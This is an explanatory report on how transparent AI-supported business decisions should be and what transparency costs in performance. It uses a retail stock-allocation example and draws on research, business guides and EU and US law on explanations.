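# Transparency in AI-supported business decisions: what decision-makers need to see and what it costs in performance

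## What makes an AI-supported business decision transparent?

In an AI-supported business decision, a person receives a prediction or recommendation from an AI system and is free not to follow it. Firms make these decisions when they order stock, set prices, screen job applicants or grant credit. Most of the systems use machine learning, in which software finds a pattern in past records that relates certain inputs (last month's sales, the season, the price) to an output (next week's sales), then applies that pattern to new cases. The pattern is called the model.

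*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines transparency as the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. This information ranges from design decisions and training data to the structure of the model, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. A manager can therefore know a great deal about one part of a decision and nothing about another, so it helps to break a single decision into its parts.

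### One decision, from sales records to outcome

A clothing retailer has to decide how many winter jackets to send to one of its stores next week. A model uses the store's sales records, and perhaps the calendar and planned promotions, to predict demand for 50 jackets. Other software turns this prediction into a recommendation to ship 57. The extra seven come from a calculation that weighs the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock. An allocator, the employee who divides stock among the stores, then ships 57 or overrides the system and ships a different number. By the end of the week, the store either has sold out or has jackets left.

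The prediction and the recommendation are open to different objections. The prediction of 50 is a claim about customer demand, and an allocator who knows that roadworks will close the street has reason to doubt it. The recommendation of 57 also depends on an assumption about whether too much or too little stock costs the firm more. She may accept the forecast and still think the firm gives too much weight to avoiding empty shelves.

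The jacket example is invented, but Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a similar real situation at Tapestry, the company behind Coach and Kate Spade. In the study, allocators decided which products went to which stores and in what quantity. For half of the decisions, they received a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data together with promotions and holidays.

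Researchers often study a simplified version of this situation. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) treats a recommendation as a proposed answer and a confidence, which is the probability the system assigns to that answer being right. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the task alone. A real allocator has more options than these two, since she can also ship 53.

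### What the retailer can make visible

At each step there is something to show the allocator, and the firm can show one item without the others.

| Item | Step | For the jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Input | Which weeks of sales went into the model, and whether promotions, holidays and out-of-stock weeks did too |
| Model logic | Prediction | The rule that turns past sales into a forecast, for any store and any week |
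| Reasons for this output | Prediction | What brought this week's forecast to 50 when last week's was 44 |
| Uncertainty | Prediction | The range in which demand will probably fall, say 38 to 64 |
| Objective | Recommendation | The costs that the software assigns to a lost sale and to a leftover jacket |
| Past performance | Outcome | How far earlier forecasts for this store missed, and how earlier overrides turned out |

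Published checklists cover more than this. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, groups what an organisation can disclose into the system's context, the system itself, the model and the datasets. Its entries include ruled-out uses, functional limitations and a comparison with alternative systems. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, adds a "responsibility explanation", which states who is accountable at each stage of design and deployment and whom to contact for a human review. Much of this is documentation about the system, and an allocator could read all of it without learning why this week's number is 57.

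Even the list of inputs, the plainest item, can matter a good deal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American judges use for the risk that a person will be arrested again after release. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin thinks it possible that many do not know this. Similarly, the allocator with the roadworks cannot tell whether to lower the 50 unless she knows whether it already accounts for the closure.

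As NIST points out, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate.

### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An interpretable model is one simple enough in form for a person to read it directly. Short decision trees and points-based scores are the usual examples, and so is a weighted average. Suppose the store sold 54 jackets last week, 48 the week before and 43 the week before that, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast is then

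0.5 × 54 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.2 × 43 = 50.

The allocator can check this on paper. She can also see what it leaves out. For instance, a promotion next week would not change the forecast.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several standards for how simple a model must be to count as transparent. Under the strictest, a person must be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Under a weaker one, each part must have a plain meaning, even if there are too many parts to consider at once. A model's type is a poor guide to whether it meets either standard. Lipton notes that a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warns against reading too much into individual weights, because the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending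 on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible, but that an interpretable model is usually one whose designer has constrained its form, often by keeping it short.

A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow from inputs to output. According to Rudin, this may be because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because it is proprietary. A firm that buys software can gain access to a simple but secret formula through a clause in the contract. But if the forecast comes from several hundred decision trees voting together, the allocator will not be able to follow how the trees produced it, even if the vendor hands over all the code.

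For complicated models, developers offer post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is built. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) uses the common division into global explanations, which cover the model as a whole, and local explanations, which cover one output. A global explanation might state that recent sales matter more than the calendar across all stores, while a local one would explain this store's 50 jackets. One form of local explanation is a feature attribution, which divides the prediction into contributions from the inputs, such as six jackets for last week's rise in sales and four for the coming holiday. Another is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, with two fewer sales last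 week, the system would have recommended 56 jackets. Developers can also train an interpretable model to imitate the black box, called a surrogate model, and show the allocator that instead.

With any of these, the allocator reads an explanation rather than the model that produced the forecast. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

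Agreement on outputs is also a weak test, since two models can produce the same numbers in different ways. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a model uses age and criminal history but not race, yet a surrogate may still predict its outputs well from race because the three are correlated in the data. Anyone who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. In the jacket example, the black box might use temperature while the surrogate uses school holidays. Nobody would notice the difference in most winters, but in a warm December the allocator would see a reason that has nothing to do with the forecast in front of her.

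Rudin concludes that firms and courts should stop explaining black-box models where the stakes are high, but Lipton argues that an explanation may be useful even if it doesn't show how the model works. For example, it may point the user to similar past cases to judge for herself.

### A vocabulary without agreement

The literature defines transparency and related terms inconsistently. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. Garouani and colleagues reverse these definitions. De Bock, Coussement and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Operational Research*, a review for people who build business planning tools, use understandability, comprehensibility, interpretability and transparency interchangeably. Lipton treats transparency as narrower than interpretability and defines it as some understanding of the model's mechanism.

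Interviews with practitioners and a literature review in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found no consensus on terminology, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still calls it inconsistent. Usage is drifting somewhat towards a convention, however. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) treats interpretability as a quality of the model itself, which developers typically achieve by design, while *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of the whole system and its governance.

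The rest of this report follows that shift in usage. "Transparency" is the broad term and covers everything in the table above. "Interpretable" describes a model that a person can read directly. "Explanation" means a post-hoc account of a black box, unless the context shows otherwise. Where a source uses one of these words differently, its point is restated in the terms defined here.

### Three measures of performance

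When people ask whether transparency reduces performance, they may mean model accuracy, decision quality or the financial result. Model accuracy is how close the predictions come to what happens, measured for the jackets by the average gap between forecast and demand. Decision quality is how good the final choices are after a person has accepted or overridden the system, measured here by how close the number shipped comes to the number the store needed. The financial result is what the firm gains or loses, including the allocator's time. The three often rise and fall together, but a firm can improve one and damage another.

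A more accurate forecast can lose more money, because errors of equal size can have unequal costs. Demand above the forecast may empty the shelf, while demand below it leaves stock that the firm has to hold (Kourentzes et al., 2019, *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*). Suppose a lost jacket sale costs the retailer $40, a leftover jacket costs $10, and demand is 50 every week. Model A forecasts 47 in half the weeks and 53 in the other half. Model B always forecasts 55. If the store stocks the forecast quantity, A misses by three jackets and loses $75 a week on average. B misses by five but loses only $50, because its errors are all leftover jackets, which cost less than lost sales.

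A sensible recommendation step would correct for this by adding a buffer to A's forecasts. A buffer of three jackets a week reduces A's average loss to $30. But even when forecasts allow for uncertainty, greater accuracy may not lower costs. In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) ran simulations on sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, using forecasts of demand quantiles (levels that demand should stay below with a given probability). Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When losing sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for products that sell only occasionally.

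Accuracy and decision quality come apart because the person does not use every output. In the set-up of Bansal and colleagues, a correct final decision earns 1 point, a mistake costs β points, and solving the task alone costs a further λ in effort. Someone who gets a share *a* of cases right unaided should accept a recommendation only when the system's confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β).

For a person who never errs, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the confidence threshold is 0.75. Below it she does the work herself, so extra accuracy there doesn't help her. A model that gives up some of that accuracy to be confidently right in more of the other cases saves her effort. On one artificial dataset, retraining a linear model for the team's payoff cut its accuracy from 0.858 to 0.693 but raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. The experiments also tested two types of model on each of four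 real datasets covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. In all eight cases the retrained model had a lower payoff than the original, although its calculated expected payoff had risen in six of them. The experiments also used the formula above in place of a real person. The argument is therefore sound in theory but has little support from real data.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field study at Tapestry in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Allocators accepted more recommendations from a model they could not interpret than from one they could, and did better at the task with it. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference, because the two models performed similarly.

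More accurate decisions can also earn less, because care takes time. Under the payoffs used by Bansal and colleagues, a person who solves every case herself and never errs nets 0.5 points per case. If she instead accepts every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time, she nets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per case, even though a fifth of her decisions are now wrong.

Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to gaps like this between a model's score on test data and the consequences of using it. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. In the records, those patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. A retailer can make the same mistake. If a store kept running out of jackets last winter, its records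 show low sales, and a model that predicts those sales accurately will recommend sending it few jackets again.

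## Why do business guides and laws ask for transparency?

Business guides ask for transparency partly so that staff can catch errors. For example, an allocator who knows that the sales records include weeks when the shelves were empty might notice that a recommendation is too low. The guides also expect transparency to make staff readier to use the system, allow someone to answer for each decision, and help the firm learn from the model and meet its legal duties.

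The guides often start from a 2019 complaint about Apple's credit card business, which had offered a woman one-twentieth of her husband's credit limit. Apple representatives reportedly swore to her that they were not discriminating and attributed the limit to the algorithm, but could not say why it was so low, according to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), the summary of a Harvard Business Review article by Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens.

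The complaint raises two problems, possible discrimination and the lack of a reason. Anyone with the lending data can investigate discrimination by comparing the credit limits of men and women with similar finances. New York's financial regulator analysed the issuing bank's data and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the customer service and the lack of transparency. This finding about customers as a group doesn't explain why a particular customer received a low limit.

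### What each benefit depends on

Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens advise firms with little digital experience to start employees on simple models and bring in complex ones later. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, INSEAD Knowledge's adaptation of their article, explains that employees in such firms understand AI less and therefore trust it less. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies from a publicly funded German project, warns that people lose trust after seeing a system make an error that nobody can explain.

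This benefit arises only if people accept more recommendations when they understand the model, and if those recommendations are better than their own choices. At Tapestry, allocators accepted fewer recommendations from the model they could read. If the recommendations are poor, an explanation that persuades staff to accept them makes decisions worse.

An explanation can expose an error only if it matches what the model does and the reader has knowledge that the model lacks. A quality inspector who learns that the system rejected a part because of a shadow in the photograph can put the part back. She also needs time to check each case. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* points out that careful review reduces the efficiency gains a firm was promised, so reviewers may only skim.

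Bias is a partial exception, because a firm can often find it without an explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses the philosopher Krishnan's argument that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct it without making the model explainable. To check outcomes this way, the firm must know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. An explanation may then help it find the cause. The business school MIT Sloan recommends showing how models reach decisions so that teams can review unusual patterns, including "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes.

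A company can answer for a decision only if it can give the reasons that actually produced it and someone has the authority to change it. A clerk who can say how much each input contributed to the result still cannot answer for the decision without the power to reopen the case. *Responsible AI in Business* gives loan applications and insurance claims as examples because these decisions have direct financial or legal consequences. It also includes the screening of job applicants, where an employer may have to justify its decision to the works council as well as to the candidate.

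The guides say less about what a firm can learn from transparency. INSEAD Knowledge mentions that a surrogate model can help developers understand and improve the black-box model. Learning about customers is harder, because the patterns in the model would have to reflect causes. Suppose a feature attribution assigns eight jacket sales to last month's promotion. If the retailer always runs its promotion in the first cold week of the season, the cold may have caused those sales, in which case a promotion in a mild week would sell fewer jackets.

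Legal compliance depends on the wording of each statute, and several of them require much less than an explanation of the model.

### Which advice rests on data

Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens compared simple and complex models on nearly 100 datasets and report that in about 70% of cases a more explainable model was no less accurate, a claim that a later section examines. But comparing accuracy cannot show that staff trust the simple model more or catch more of its mistakes. They cite earlier research for the effect on trust.

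The largest survey in this literature, reported by BCG in 2026, covers "responsible AI" programmes, which include policies, training, testing and monitoring. None of the published figures measures explainability. BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review collected the 1,221 responses from 70 countries in 2025. Of the respondents, 85% were putting such programmes in place, up from 52% with a programme in 2022, but only 25% had fully mature ones, up from 16%.

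BCG also cites research in which leaders in responsible AI were twice as likely as other firms to see business benefits from it. Well-run firms may be better both at responsible AI and at getting business benefits. BCG also recommends its own testing tools in the same report.

Most respondents (87%) said that internal groups mainly hold their organisation accountable for its use of AI, while 7.5% named outside regulators. Few firms see regulators as the main source of pressure, though legal duties may still shape what boards ask for.

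*Responsible AI in Business* promises faster trust, quicker audits and lower liability, but gives no measurements of them. It recommends at least basic explanation methods for every AI system, although it also tells firms to decide first whether a model only has to perform well or whether others must be able to understand its decisions. McKinsey's *Why businesses need explainable AI* suggests making explainability a guiding principle and setting up a governance committee. This advice may be sensible, but it is professional opinion. MIT Sloan cites researchers who found that AI teams are mostly "creating the playbook as they go".

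### Can human oversight replace explanation?

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of 30 experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. *AI Explainability*, the resulting article, reports that 23 of them (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed. The article also mentions a wider survey, but only the panel voted on this question, so the result reflects the beliefs of a selected group of academics and practitioners.

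The main argument for transparency is that people cannot check what they do not understand. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warns that people who cannot see how a system reaches its conclusions will approve them without scrutiny. Others want explanations for the people affected, who need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it.

The dissent comes mostly from doubts that explanation is feasible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management calls explainability "a fallacy," arguing that AI systems have become about as complex as the human brain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute holds that oversight does not remove the need for explanation, but says that where explanation is impossible, strong oversight and domain expertise are needed in its place.

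The article recommends that firms compare how often people reject the system's output in use with how often they did so in testing, flag some cases for escalation, and show confidence scores. An overseer can do all of this even if the system is a black box. The panel's argument is therefore persuasive for a person judging a single case, who has little basis for a decision without the system's reasons, but less so for a manager watching a system over thousands of cases. The article also acknowledges that inventory and pricing recommendations may need less frequent oversight than a surprising medical diagnosis.

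### Buijsman's case against relying on accuracy

Some philosophers reject the demand for explanations. London, as discussed by Buijsman, argues that a hospital that chooses an explainable but less accurate system harms the patients whose diseases it misses as a result. London adds that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. Durán and Jongsma hold that people are justified in trusting the output of a demonstrably reliable process even if nobody can understand how the process works.

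Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, the system's accuracy alone does not determine them. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

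These results support Buijsman's claim that people can make poor decisions even with accurate models. They do not show that explanations would help, and he concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He replies that participants were also no better at predicting the system's outputs, so the explanations had not given them real understanding. He cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance. His reply is reasonable as a philosophical argument, but it is of little help to a manager choosing among the methods now on sale.

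Buijsman's other outcome-based argument concerns mistakes that people discover later. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong income figure if she knows which data the lender used. If the figure is right but the reasoning is wrong, she needs to know the reasoning to contest it. The lender also needs to know the reasoning to keep the error from recurring, although he admits that developers can often do little beyond retraining the model on different data.

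Other arguments for transparency would hold even if explanations changed no outcomes. Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand the rules that others apply to them so that they can plan their lives and protest against mistakes. Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others must be able to justify that power. These arguments are strongest for decisions about hiring and credit and have almost no force for decisions about a shipment of jackets.

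Buijsman grants that there is no outcome-based objection to a black box if it still leads to better results after all the human difficulties. People must be able to explain the final decision, but a firm can arrange its work so that the explanation does not depend on the model. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold, while employees assess the rest without AI. A person has therefore examined every rejected claim and can give reasons for the decision.

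The arrangement works because a claimant has no reason to contest a payment. The insurer bears the cost of claims it should not have paid, and checks a sample to keep the system accurate. Stock orders are different because the retailer loses money on too many jackets as well as too few. A closer match is another of Buijsman's examples, a system that suggests which tests to run on a patient with possible sepsis and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. The retail equivalent would point the allocator to stores with unusual sales and let her set the quantity.

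### Where the law leaves no choice

The EU's AI Act applies its main transparency duties to "high-risk" systems. As the National Law Review notes, these include systems for employment, education and credit assessment. Ordinary demand forecasting for a clothing shop is not on the list. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, the firm that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could comply with a black-box system if its documentation is good.

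Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay alert to the tendency to trust machines too much. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises Article 26 as requiring the deployer to tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work, and to tell people when it uses one in decisions about them. The deployer does not have to give reasons in either notice.

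Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The text does not give them a right to see how the model works. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the information must be good enough for consumers to challenge the decision.

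The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Responsible AI in Business* predates the change. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much a rejected job applicant can do with it now, because the other rules for the systems it covers have not yet taken effect.

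The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

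The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, whereas in an AI-supported decision a person decides. The right can still apply to some AI-supported decisions, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Before the AI Act's adoption, the research programme AlgoSoc published a commentary that questioned what Article 86 would add to the GDPR. One answer is that Article 86 covers any qualifying decision made "on the basis of" a system's output, including one that a manager made after reading a recommendation.

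In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to a lender's reasons for turning them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender does not have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but this could not remove the duty to give reasons, which is in the statute itself.

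The credit rules require lenders to give reasons but don't specify the type of model, so INSEAD Knowledge goes too far in claiming that interpretable models are "the only option" where the law requires explanations. A lender that uses a black box takes on extra risk, though, because an inaccurate post-hoc explanation of the model may lead it to send the applicant the wrong reasons.

| Duty | Who must inform | Who receives the information | What they receive | Status in October 2026 |
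|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deploying firm | Instructions, accuracy, known limits | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deploying firm | Overseer | The means to interpret and override outputs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deploying firm | Workers and people affected | Notice that the firm uses the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
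| AI Act, Article 86 | Deploying firm | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Listed as applying since August 2026; practical effect unclear |
| GDPR access right | Organisation that controls the data | Person affected | The procedure and principles applied to their data | In force |
| US credit law | Lender | Credit applicant | Specific reasons for the refusal | In force |

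Of these duties, only Article 14 is meant for the person who receives the recommendation, and it applies only to high-risk systems. None of them gives the allocator with the 57 jackets a legal right to an explanation, so her employer and its software vendor decide what she sees.

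## What does a manager need to see before acting on a recommendation?

A manager needs to see whatever could change her choice for the better. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, measures this as the value of information:

value of information = expected payoff of the best choice with it − expected payoff of the best choice without it.

An expected payoff is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

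### A promotion that may not run

Suppose the clothing retailer has planned a jacket promotion for next week, but there is a 20% chance that head office will cancel it. The allocator can send the store a large shipment or a small one.

| Shipment | Promotion runs (80%) | Promotion cancelled (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $900 | $300 | $780 |
| Small | $600 | $500 | $580 |

If she knows nothing more, she should send the large shipment and expect $780. If she learns the promotion's status before she ships, she can send the small shipment whenever head office has cancelled it. That raises her expected payoff to 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 500 = $820, so the information is worth $40.

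In practice, the manager may hear from a colleague that the promotion has been cancelled and still ship too much, because the system recommends the large shipment and she assumes that the recommendation already accounts for the cancellation. If her screen shows that the forecast assumes the promotion will run, she can see that the recommendation is out of date. Showing her that assumption raises her expected payoff from $780 to $820.

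The example also shows that a manager does not need to see information that cannot change her decision. The large shipment remains the better choice until the chance of cancellation passes 60%, where both shipments have an expected payoff of $540. A display that can only move her estimate between 5% and 50% is therefore worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it is. A Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, gives the same rule that information has no value if it will not change the decision.

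The slide also states that free information cannot make anyone worse off. This is true of an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but real people may misread an AI system's output or give it too much or too little weight (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). The $40 is therefore the most the retailer can gain from the display, and a confusing display could cost the retailer money.

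### Six things worth showing

Which information passes this test depends on the decision, but six kinds often do: the objective, the system's record on similar cases, the uncertainty, the inputs it used and those it lacked, the reasons for the recommendation in this case, and what would change it.

A manager needs to see the software's objective in case the costs in it are wrong for a particular store. At the earlier costs of $40 for a lost sale and $10 for a leftover jacket, the best shipment is the quantity that demand has an 80% chance of not exceeding, because 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8. Suppose that quantity is the 57 jackets in the running example. If the store is about to close for refurbishment and each leftover jacket will cost $40 to store and move, the 80% drops to 50%, and she should ship about 50 jackets. To make this correction, she needs to see the costs but doesn't need to know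 how the model forecasts demand.

The system's past accuracy helps a manager decide how much weight to give its recommendation against her own judgement. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every store and every week, so it does not help her identify which recommendations to doubt. Her own store's record in similar weeks is more useful, for example that the forecast came within five jackets in 14 of the last 20 promotion weeks.

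Stating a model's accuracy as a count of correct answers also seems to matter. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each. Workers who saw only the model's answers were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also saw its accuracy were right 74.6%. But workers followed the model more when the experimenters falsely gave its accuracy as 50% than when they gave no figure. This effect largely disappeared when the experimenters added that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

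A manager needs to see how uncertain a recommendation is so she can judge whether her own knowledge could change the decision. For the promotion, she needs to know that the chance of cancellation is nearer 20% than 60%, and a more precise figure would not help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 online workers per condition classified 50 beer reviews as positive or negative. Alone they were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. Workers who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

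The researchers first had to correct the model's confidence scores, which poorly predicted how often it was right. A retailer would likewise need to check how reliable a range of 38 to 64 jackets is before showing it. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the confidence score, because no group saw the model's answer without it.

A system's inputs are worth showing when the system and the manager have different information. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". People could make little use of these two facts, but one of the models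 could use them.

Participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only that model's prediction. An ordinary feature attribution did no better, at 5.88 points. When the screen also highlighted the facts on which the model added most to people's own judgement, the error fell by 6.94 points. Highlighting did not help with a second, similarly accurate model that used only the four facts people could read. The researchers designed the task to give the first model information that participants lacked, and they present the result as a proof of concept. The allocator's screen could similarly highlight a holiday she had overlooked rather than last week's sales, which she already knows. The screen should also list what the model doesn't take into account, such as the roadworks outside the store.

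Seeing the reasons for a forecast helps a manager when she can check one of them. If a jacket forecast is high because sales rose last week, and she knows the rise came from a school's bulk order, she has grounds to ship fewer.

Telling a manager what would change the output is useful when it gives her a real alternative. A note that the system would recommend the small shipment if there were no promotion gives her both the alternative and the condition for choosing it. The earlier counterfactual may be accurate, but it only changed the recommendation from 57 jackets to 56, which makes no difference to the store.

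### Measuring what an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve decisions, whereas developers often judge them by their fidelity or by whether users like them. The paper begins with a proof that a post-hoc explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already sees the model's inputs and its prediction. The software computes the explanation from those inputs and that prediction, so the explanation contains no new information about the world.

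An explanation of this kind can help people only because they don't use all the information they have. For example, an allocator cannot weigh 16 weeks of sales in her head. The proof also assumes she sees every input, which is often untrue in a firm. If she has never seen the promotion calendar the model uses, an explanation that mentions it gives her new information.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that people leave much of the useful information in AI predictions unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the decision value available in the task, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

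The framework in *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses three quantities, which the promotion example can illustrate:

- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information about each case. For the allocator this is $40, the difference between $780 and $820. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's decisions do not already capture. If the allocator already switches to the small shipment in half of the cancelled weeks, she earns $800 on average and $20 remains.
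- The behavioural value is the change in results when people receive the explanation, which only an experiment can measure. If it leads her to switch in three-quarters of the cancelled weeks, she earns $810 and the explanation is worth $10.

A firm can estimate the first two before it pays for an explanation tool, using past cases and the decisions staff made without the tool. If there is little left to gain, it can skip the tool. But the estimates require known outcomes. A retailer never observes how many more jackets it would have sold if it hadn't run out, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

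Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the framework to the experiments on fake hotel reviews and on positive and negative reviews. In the experiment on fake reviews, shading the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the model's answer alone (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). In the other experiment, four kinds of explanation, each tested on beer and book reviews, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

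The framework accounts for this difference. Without explanations, people looking for fake reviews captured only about a fifth of the available value, so they had plenty of room to improve. In the other task, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. The researchers argue that their method would have predicted the poor result, but they knew the result when they did the analysis, so a prediction made before an experiment would be a better test.

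Shading words at random also raised accuracy in the fake-review task, by 7 points (3 to 10). Random shading cannot help anyone understand a review or a model. Any shading probably made people more willing to follow the model, which was far better at the task than they were, since unaided workers were right only 51% of the time. If the model had been less accurate than the workers, following it more often would have lowered their accuracy. A firm that measures only how much decisions improve cannot tell whether people understand the system or have just been persuaded to follow it, so it also needs to look at the cases in which the system was wrong.

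### Do managers understand the displays they like?

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested explanations on HR managers in Germany and kept 410 of 427 responses. They rebuilt part of a real vendor's dashboard that ranks job applicants. The top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants ranked below, and the dashboard didn't show why.

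All the managers first assessed this plain version, then a second version with one of three randomly assigned explanations: the features that mattered most, a "what if?" counterfactual, or the model's general ranking criteria. They rated qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and judged five factual statements about the display, answering yes, no or "you can't tell".

Average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each explanation, from about 3. The gains were statistically significant only among managers who had rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high. Scores for understanding changed quite differently, as the table shows with the average number of correct answers out of five before and after the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

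| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Guessing at random among the three answers would give an average score of 1.67, so most managers understood little of either version. Showing the ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of knowledge, though managers rated that version above the plain one. An employer that chose a display by asking staff which they preferred could easily have picked the version they understood less well.

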